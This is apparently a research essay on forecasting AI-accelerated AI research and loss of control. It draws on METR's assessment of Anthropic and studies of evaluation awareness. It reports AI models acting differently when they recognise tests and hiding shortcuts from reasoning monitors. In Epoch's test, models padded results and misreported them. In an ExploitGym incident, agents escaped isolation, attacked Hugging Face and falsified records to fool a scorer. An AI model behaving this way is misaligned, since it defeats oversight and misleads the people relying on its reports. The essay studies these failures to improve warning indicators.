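People also have to keep writing harder tests. If AI research sped up several times over, models might reach the top of the benchmarks before anyone had replaced them, and the index would understate the acceleration. AI systems might help write tests, but they weren't good at it in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

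Before AI could do the research alone, people would have to hand over tasks that take judgement, such as designing evaluations and choosing research directions. The ECI and time horizon are both based mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so a model could get much better at choosing research directions without an unusual rise in either.

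## Did indicators see AI speeding up AI research in 2026?

People did the research both before and after the change of method in 2024. By 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of it, so that year's speed-up lets us test indicators on a change that is at least partly unprecedented. An indicator could have predicted the speed-up or detected it once it had begun, but neither would have shown that AI was the cause, which a warning of recursive self-improvement also has to show.

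### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the data also covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to them.

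METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks), describes this index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first.

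METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, one year of Anthropic's progress would equal about two years at the earlier pace. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the rivals' scores distort the comparison. Anthropic may also have been partly catching up. Suppose its best model starts five points behind a rival's, the rival gains 14 points a year, and Anthropic speeds up from 14 points a year to 27. Anthropic would draw level in under five months. Until then, its own index would rise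 nearly twice as fast as before, while the industry record would keep rising by 14 points a year.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of research progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Even with that evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

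METR also disclosed facts that bear on its independence. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised the redactions. None of this suggests that the conclusion is wrong. But the published numbers alone are compatible with a fairly modest speed-up, so the case for a doubling depends on trusting METR's judgement of evidence that only a few people have seen.

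### A threshold made from past rates

Anthropic had already set a threshold at which such a speed-up should count as a warning in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that automated research caused the speed-up, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

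The first condition sets an alarm level from past jumps, and the words "fastest sustained" determine which past rate it doubles. The public ECI rose by about 8 points a year before the 2024 change and about 15 after it. Doubling the older rate would give a threshold of about 16 points a year, which the reasoning models of 2024–25 almost reached while people were still doing the research. Doubling the newer rate gives about 30. Anthropic chose the faster baseline, which avoids an alarm that the last human-made jump could nearly have set off.

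But the 2024 jump was close to a doubling, so another new training method of the same strength, invented entirely by people, could meet the first condition. Only the condition about causes distinguishes that case from AI speeding up its own development.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production software. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

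The private version was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

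This is a reasonable complaint, because nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's later interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to a standard error of about 16 per cent. With that error, there is a 46 per cent chance that the true figure is above 2 when the estimate is 1.97, and a nearly 40 per cent chance when it is 1.9. A company that waits for its central estimate to cross 2 could stay just below it for months while the chance that the true figure had already crossed was close to even. It would be better to decide in advance what probability of having crossed 2 should trigger the alarm.

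METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. That same week, Anthropic said in its US filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

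The three positions differ less about the facts than about how much doubt the threshold allows. They may differ partly over the word "overall", since METR measured well-specified tasks and is unsure how far the result extends to other work. They may also differ over AI's share of the increase. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace only 1.8-fold. It is unclear from Cotra's description of the two conditions whether that is enough.

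The threshold does cover a gap that METR pointed out in May. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR objected that the company's argument overlooked large accelerations before research was fully automated, and asked for evidence that would give earlier warning. A threshold set at full automation would still not have been met in November.

### Who expected it?

Most forecasters outside the company expected much less. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now infers a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, under its most aggressive model, that outcome had a probability of less than 4 per cent. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration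 either.

If a model gave the actual outcome only a 4 per cent chance, that is strong but not conclusive evidence against the model. A forecaster who had trusted it and a rival model predicting faster progress equally, and whose rival model gave the same outcome a 30 per cent chance, should now favour the rival by 7.5 to 1, or about 88 per cent. That calculation treats the speed-up of 1.7 as known. If there is an even chance that this estimate is wrong and the true speed-up is one that both models considered equally likely, the forecaster should be only about 69 per cent confident in the rival.

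The AI Futures Project had erred in the other direction a year before, when *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025. Its model included a research feedback loop, so blind extrapolation of a trend doesn't explain the miss. A model can include the right mechanism and still get the timing wrong if its inputs are poor.

Outsiders had poor data. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones, and that the acceleration is visible only when those are counted. The companies also run their AI systems on far more computing power than ordinary users can. By August, the speed-up that forecasters considered unlikely had probably been under way for months. They had missed something already happening, which is easier to correct than a failure to predict the future.

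Some information available before METR's report suggested a speed-up. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks earlier, put it at 1.5 times or more. Benjamin Todd has since shown that if the trend in Anthropic's internal automation figures continued, Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz thinks anyone extrapolating such figures could have come close to METR's result. He may be right, but he argued this after the result was out, so a backtest should give his argument little weight.

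So the record supports the sceptics on anticipation. Neither the trend indicators that had tracked earlier jumps nor the forecasters who were looking for this one gave clear warning of it. Measures of how much research AI was doing might have worked better, but outsiders had too few of them to find out.

### What the index registered, and when

Anthropic's index showed the speed-up clearly, but public data barely showed it. In June 2026, eight months into the faster period, the record score on the public ECI was still on the trend line of the earlier reasoning models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to about 1.9 and made the single-jump explanation much less plausible.

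Detecting a speedup takes time, even with internal data. If an index that used to rise by 14 points a year starts rising 1.9 times as fast, it gains roughly one extra point a month. If each model's score is uncertain by four points either way, the extra gain takes about four months to match that uncertainty. A company can shorten this wait by testing many models, including unreleased ones. Outsiders have to wait for releases and then for somebody to run the tests.

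The index is also becoming less sensitive. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, though their evidence comes only from public models. The ECI relates capability to benchmark scores through an S-shaped curve, so a gain in capability changes the score less when the model is already far above the benchmark's difficulty. On a benchmark with a slope of 4, a gain of 0.1 units, about two months of progress at the old pace, raises the score from 50 to 60 per cent if the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If the model is already one unit above the benchmark, the same gain raises the score from 98.2 to 98.8 per cent, a difference that random variation would easily hide. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were already below the level of Claude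 Mythos Preview in April, which made the model's score less certain.

Companies might also have produced some of the apparent gain by training models for the tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to pass a college entrance exam. They gave models real tasks from their own organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work as they would a colleague's. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. Their successors top the public ECI, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that they did not meet the standard for an employee either.

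That is good evidence that a high index doesn't mean a model can do a whole job, but it is weaker evidence against the acceleration. If training for tests added five points to every model's score, the index would be five points too high throughout, but its slope would be the same. Training for tests would create a false acceleration only if it intensified, and in the example above it would have to account for about 13 extra points in a single year. Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that companies report with ones they don't, and found a difference worth only about three points. However, they used public benchmarks, and Anthropic's are mostly internal, so nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison on those.

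This is the best result so far for the view that past successes count as evidence. On the "until" hypothesis, an indicator works until AI does the research. AI did part of the research in 2026, so the two hypotheses may have made different predictions for the first time. Suppose the index had a 90 per cent chance of registering this speed-up under "always" and a 70 per cent chance under "until", which is still high because the research was only partly automated. A forecaster who gave "always" a 25 per cent probability should now raise it to 30 per cent. This small update depends on METR's unpublished evidence that progress really had sped up, because the index can't be checked against itself.

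### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra estimates a factor of about ten, in several steps that each rely on a separate assumption.

Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add. If extra compute contributes *c* per year and better algorithms contribute *s*, total progress is *c* + *s*. For total progress to double while *c* stays the same, algorithms must contribute 2(*c* + *s*) − *c* = 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. That multiple is 3 if the two contributions used to be equal and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as algorithms, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of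 it are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. At a faster pace, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring used to offset this, but it has not sped up, so AI has to provide more and more help to sustain the new pace. She estimates that after several months the labour speed-up may have to be about tenfold. She compares this to researchers having ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks no amount of hiring could have matched it.

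The second step is the least certain, because Anthropic may have bought more computing power for experiments as its researchers became more productive. The table shows how much labour the first two steps would require under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Labour needed if algorithms improve twice as fast | If they improve three times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights, computing power for experiments on its old trend (Cotra) | 4-fold | 9-fold |
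| Labour weighted 0.55, computing power on its old trend | 3.5-fold | 7.4-fold |
| Computing power for experiments rises in step with labour | 2-fold | 3-fold |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but that doesn't establish how much compute went to experiments. The scenario in the bottom row is therefore still possible, in which case the labour speed-up would be far below tenfold.

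Reports from staff seem to support the higher figure. Anthropic employees informally put their speed-up from internal models at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own estimate. But in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered even a fourfold figure very unlikely, if it meant that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Counts of output are more precise than staff reports but measure productivity less directly. Engineers at Anthropic were adding eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026, and Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

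Cotra concludes from the tenfold estimate that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year, if better AI keeps speeding up the people who make it. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating over the coming year, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. But the extrapolation assumes that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, and Cunningham and colleagues' central estimate of its strength was little more than half of what that would take. Cotra's own last step also counts against the extrapolation, because if faster research uses up ideas faster, some of each gain goes into maintaining the existing pace.

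### Two models try to invent a training method

The best evidence that AI is still far from doing AI research by itself comes from a test by Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-made technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access, and each had to do everything from having the idea to analysing the results.

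GPT-5.6 Sol's method recovered 15 per cent of the human method's gain when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time. The figure was 35 per cent before they accounted for how much the method slowed training. Even the smaller gain seems to have come from methods that the model had already learned. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score, and the records show that they knew what this would do. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true value. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. An indicator based on AI systems' reports on their own research would therefore be too high, and people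 would have to spend time checking every result.

Newer models did somewhat better, but probably because they remembered the answer. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the same method and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye infer that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

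These results can be reconciled with METR's, because METR measured how much faster people and AI work together, while Epoch AI removed the people. If people must still do a tenth of a project and AI does the rest in almost no time, the project goes about ten times as fast, but AI can't finish it alone. METR likewise found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". In terms of Cotra's milestones, AI could have reached parity in some parts of the work without reaching adequacy in the whole.

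Still, the test should lower confidence in a tenfold labour speed-up. AI can't save nine tenths of researchers' time unless it carries out experiments reliably, and the models in the test often didn't. The test involved only one technique and one starting problem, and Anthropic's internal models may be better than the ones Epoch AI used. But it is one of the few pieces of evidence on this question that come from outside the companies and are open to inspection.

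### Could the index show the cause?

An index of benchmark scores rises the same way whether humans or AI do the research. Anthropic faced this problem in April, when it was assessing Claude Mythos Preview and its index had started rising faster. According to a passage andsoitis posted in a discussion thread, the cause Anthropic could identify was specific human advances, made without meaningful help from the models then available. In November, METR looked at a longer stretch of the same index and guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent.

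Both statements could be correct. METR thinks that other factors probably influenced the early acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. But nobody could have inferred this from the slope of the index, which would look the same if human advances had caused all of the acceleration. The 80 per cent figure comes from interviews and measures that Anthropic has redacted, and METR calls it substantially uncertain.

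Tadepalli argues that the true share is below half because Anthropic probably also bought more computing power for research. Labour has a weight of 0.55 in his formula, so if labour and computing power grew in proportion, labour would account for 55 per cent of their combined effect. That would reduce METR's 80 per cent to 44 per cent.

Whether to count this way depends on the question. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, AI caused the purchase, and a forecaster estimating how far the acceleration would have gone without AI should count both. Someone deciding what to regulate should keep the two separate, because on Tadepalli's account a limit on computing power for research would slow progress considerably. A forecaster watching for recursive self-improvement should also separate them, since a company can run short of chips or money while its AI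 keeps getting better.

This part of the record supports the third view, that forecasters should trust an indicator only as far as they have tested the mechanism behind it. The index could provide a warning, but people had to examine labour, experiments and algorithms separately to interpret it. The record also shows that this view is hard to apply, because companies are least willing to publish the measurements it requires.

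### What a second assessment could settle

Another year of data would show whether the index made a single jump, moved to a faster trend or is accelerating. Suppose, as before, that it used to gain 14 points a year and gained 27 in the year to October 2026. A gain of about 14 in the following year would suggest a one-off jump, about 27 would suggest a steady faster pace, and clearly more than 27 would suggest that each gain is speeding up the next. Errors of several points wouldn't obscure the difference, as long as the benchmarks are hard enough. METR and Anthropic would therefore need to add harder ones now, before they know how the next models will score.

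Repeating the same measurements would help less in identifying the cause. To do that, METR would need yearly figures for staff, AI use and the computing power spent on experiments. If progress stayed fast while AI's share of the work kept growing and computing power for experiments returned to its old trend, Tadepalli's explanation would look much weaker. If progress slowed as soon as the extra chips stopped arriving, METR's 80 per cent would look too high.

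Outside tests can provide part of the answer without anyone's permission. Owen and Bye plan to expand and repeat theirs, and each round needs a new human discovery that the models have not seen. If a model matched one unaided, that would show that AI could do alone a kind of research for which it still needed people in 2026. Anthropic could also publish the redacted measures after a delay, once they had lost most of their value to competitors. Forecasters could then check whether any of those measures had moved before the index did, which is the only way to find out whether this speed-up could have been anticipated.

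## Can indicators warn of loss of control when the system may react to being measured?

Indicators of research speed worked poorly in 2026 because the data were secret or noisy. Loss of control adds another difficulty, because a system may behave differently when people measure it. Past jumps in capability seldom raised this problem. Developers train models to score well, so forecasters could take a maths score as a fair measure of ability. (Even that may be changing, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.) But a model that can recognize a test for dangerous behaviour may behave well only during that test.

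Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of real uses, recognizes a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognizes. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = *p* × (1 − *r*).

If a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real uses (*p*) and recognizes 20 per cent of tests (*r*), the measured rate is 1.6 per cent. If a later model misbehaves in 4 per cent of real uses but recognizes 80 per cent of tests, the measured rate is 0.8 per cent. The measured rate has halved even though the true rate has doubled, and a backtest on models that seldom recognized tests would not have revealed this problem. A tester who knows *r* can correct the reading by dividing it by 1 − *r*, but small errors in *r* matter more as it rises. A reading of 0.8 per cent implies a true rate of 4 per cent if *r* is 80 per cent, and 8 per cent if *r* is 90 per cent.

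### How well can models recognize a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability, called evaluation awareness, in 12 models. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions with AI, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read the records and answered up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange seemed to have emerged naturally. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

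Each model's result is how often a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did best in its family. Small differences between models mean little, because the results also depended on which model had produced the real-use records.

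These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a model could misbehave in real use while rarely doing so in tests. Suppose the scores of test records and real records follow bell curves of equal width, and a model misbehaves only when a situation looks enough like real use to pass a threshold that just 5 per cent of tests reach. It could then misbehave in about 26 per cent of real uses at 0.76, and in about 54 per cent at 0.89. Fifty independent tests would have a 92 per cent chance of catching such a model at least once. To have an even chance of passing all fifty, the model at 0.89 would have to misbehave in no more than about 32 per cent of real uses. But tests often share the same giveaways, which makes fifty actual tests less likely to catch the model than fifty independent ones.

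Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, which is different from noticing a test unprompted. Models vary widely in how often they raise the possibility that they are being tested. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models did so less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition. Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of the records from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with a lot of autonomy, which matter most for loss of control.

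### Does recognizing a test change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed on whether recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being in a test also refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. This is only a correlation, and it might arise because crudely harmful requests both look like tests and provoke refusals. Better evidence comes from experiments in which altering a model's internal representation of being in a test changed how often it complied with harmful requests.

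However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that a reasoning model saying it is in a test has little effect on what it does. It also cites a study which found that the ability to recognize a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

The formula therefore also needs *a*, which is how often recognizing a test stops a model from misbehaving when it otherwise would have. The measured rate is then *p* × (1 − *ar*). If a model recognizes 80 per cent of tests but *a* is only 10 per cent, the measured rate is 92 per cent of the true one, and the indicator is still useful. If *a* is 100 per cent, the measured rate is only 20 per cent of the true one. Benchmarks like that of Li and colleagues estimate *r* but not *a*, which could rise suddenly if models had more to gain by hiding misbehavior.

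A model that recognises a test may also behave worse. Li and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences, in which case the indicator gives a false alarm.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being in a test that the results would have been unreliable. This was sensible because, although frequent recognition of tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, it makes a good result weak evidence of safety.

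### Google's training run

If testers can't trust what a model does in a test, they can read the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommended that developers invest in this method, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Google has since described how the method can fail. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good score without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon.

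During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone using the frequency of those words as an indicator would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

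| Shortcuts | Start of training | End of training | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 126 | up 26% |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 | down 10% |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 | about four times as many |

The frequency of telltale words fell by 61 per cent, but the number of shortcuts that the model mentioned fell by only about 10 per cent, presumably because it wrote less about each one. Both indicators fell even though the model took more shortcuts. A tester who assumed that the model still mentioned 88.8 per cent of its shortcuts would have estimated 90 at the end of training, when there were 126.

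Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Training reinforced reasoning that avoided the penalty, and the model could avoid it by not mentioning its shortcuts. This doesn't require the model to recognize tests or plan to deceive anyone. The relation between the model's stated reasoning and its actions changed once training penalized the reasoning, much as in the Lucas critique.

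Developers can avoid this mistake by not penalizing the reasoning, but the indicator can weaken for other reasons. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

Google could detect the change because it had a second measure, the solutions themselves. A developer could compare each new model's solutions with its reasoning to estimate how many shortcuts go unmentioned. But this works only for misbehaviour that leaves a trace in the finished work. A model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave has not yet left a trace to compare with its reasoning.

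### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into software through a specified weakness. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records, and describe what happened in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

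OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They spent much of their effort trying to fool the program that would score them, and about 700 attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how that program worked. As the attack grew, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on their message board quickly joined in, although their reasoning shows that they recognized it as unethical and outside the task.

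The agents knew they were being tested, and this made their behaviour worse. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their records for signs of cheating. So they looked for ways to falsify the records, and about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contain false entries. All the false entries they found were small trials meant to fool the scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records, so the false entries made the records less reliable for them too.

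The investigators' measurements also depended on AI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They say they noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but might have missed it.

Cotra wrote afterwards that her first idea of the incident was fundamentally wrong. From the first reports, she had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one agent had launched several others. She also thought that accounts of agents leaving one another notes might be garbled, and that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. In fact, they had found a way to produce the answers within hours and spent the following days trying to disguise it. She had never seen agents make sophisticated attempts to cover up misbehaviour. Her account shows that an expert who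 knew about the attack could still greatly underestimate it from public information, though this was not a failed forecast, because the attack had already happened.

There were earlier signs. Wijk and colleagues report that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. By 26 June, some had gained administrator rights on an internal system and were again leaving one another messages. The main message board began on the evening of 8 July, about two and a half days before the attack escalated.

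A simple count of messages between agents that should not be able to communicate would therefore have risen before the attack. The rise would have been hard to explain away, because the expected count was zero. This indicator doesn't depend on a model behaving honestly in a test, but it does depend on agents not altering the message records. Some agents tried to alter them, but the investigators saw none succeed.

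However, the people who made this retrodiction already knew the outcome. Its hit rate is based on one attack, and its false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody has published how many message boards led to nothing serious. An entry found in the records months later counts as a warning only if someone could have read it in time.

### A warning of worse, or a security failure?

Cotra thinks the incident was a warning of worse to come. She judged it more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier, when single agents tampered with tests or looked up answers, to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She expected that within another six months agents would be able to run a hidden operation inside such a company. She also doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because the agents in July weren't trying to hide from people. Patel's (2026) interview with her, *Ajeya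 Cotra*, has the headline "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

Many cybersecurity practitioners think OpenAI simply neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree in part. They consider the incident mainly a security failure that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented. They would spend extra money on such methods rather than on changing what AI systems are inclined to do. But they also say that controlling agents remains an unsolved problem, and that more capable agents will stay under control only if companies invest enough. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) go further, saying that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

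Kapoor and Narayanan also see support for their "continuity hypothesis". The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and people reacted strongly. However, Kapoor and Narayanan admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity.

The two readings could both be right. Known methods might have stopped the attack, and the agents might still have been inclined to join a worse one. Kapoor and Narayanan have the better case on how to prevent a repeat, since companies can fix impossible tasks and weak isolation. But their admission about precautions makes that case less reassuring, because effective methods don't help if companies don't use them.

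Cotra's estimate of "more than halfway" implies a scale from petty cheating to takeover, but nobody has built one. Her forecast extrapolates from the change between two points, and the second was an unusual test in which many tasks were impossible and thousands of agents ran at once. She may well be right that the next step would be much more serious, but the incident alone can't show how likely that step is.

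The main disagreement is whether agents will become dangerous before they become good at hiding. Kapoor and Narayanan infer from these incidents that people will see trouble early, whereas Cotra points out that the same agents could easily have been stealthier if they had been trying to fool people. Researchers could study this by staging misbehaviour with successive models and recording how much harm each could do and how often monitors caught the misbehaviour. If the detection rate fell faster than security improved, that would support Cotra's worry.

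### Are incidents small cases of loss of control?

If the attack was a small case of loss of control, forecasters finally have an event to backtest against. It resembled loss of control in that agents acted against their operators' intentions over several days, cooperated on a large scale and worked on concealment. But under Stix and colleagues' classification, it looks more like a containable deviation than a bounded loss of control.

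The agents, however, were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they were seeking lasting power. Activity against Hugging Face dropped on 12 July largely because many agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators. The attack therefore shows little about how agents would respond if people tried to stop them. It shows even less about a system that waits to act until it can win, as Yudkowsky and Soares would stress.

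Small AI incidents are evidence about loss of control only if the same causes produce both, as with the asteroid impacts in Narayanan and Kapoor's example.

Even with shared causes, a count of incidents is not enough. Suppose that AI agents cause 1,000 incidents a year with damage above $10,000, and that the number of incidents falls steadily with size:

number above damage *x* = 1,000 × (*x* / $10,000)^(−*b*).

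If *b* is 1, each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents ten times rarer. Damage above $1.4 billion, which Stix and colleagues would call bounded loss of control, would then occur about once in 140 years. If *b* is 0.7, it would occur about once in four years. These figures are invented, but they show that the same count can fit very different risks. The extrapolation also covers five orders of magnitude, and the causes might change over that range.

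### What would show that counts predict severity?

Forecasters would first need to know how many agents were running. Ten times as many incidents among ten times as many agents may only mean that companies are using more AI. Forecasters would also need to know what share of incidents monitors catch, which companies could estimate by staging some incidents and counting how many the monitors detect. If recorded incidents fall from 40 to 30 a month while the detection rate falls from 80 to 50 per cent, the true number has risen from 50 to 60. The share of incidents caught can change a lot during a single training run, as Google's showed.

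After that, forecasters could run a proper backtest. They would fix a severity scale in advance, based on features such as the number of agents involved, how long they evaded control and whether they reached outside systems. Then they would check whether a higher rate of minor incidents in a model or company was followed by a more severe incident, and whether this pattern held for models left out of the initial analysis. Severe incidents from models with few minor ones would be strong evidence against the pattern. It would also be strong evidence against it if recorded incidents fell after developers trained against the ones they caught, but hidden tests found as much misbehaviour as before.

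We would learn more from experiments on the causes of misbehaviour than from counting more incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and to remove parts of that data to see how behaviour changes. One candidate for removal is training that rewards agents for persisting with tasks that look impossible. If removing it reduced petty cheating and serious breaches by similar proportions, the two would probably share a cause, and a rise in petty cheating would be a credible warning of serious breaches. If only petty cheating fell, its count could drop while the risk of a serious breach stayed the same.

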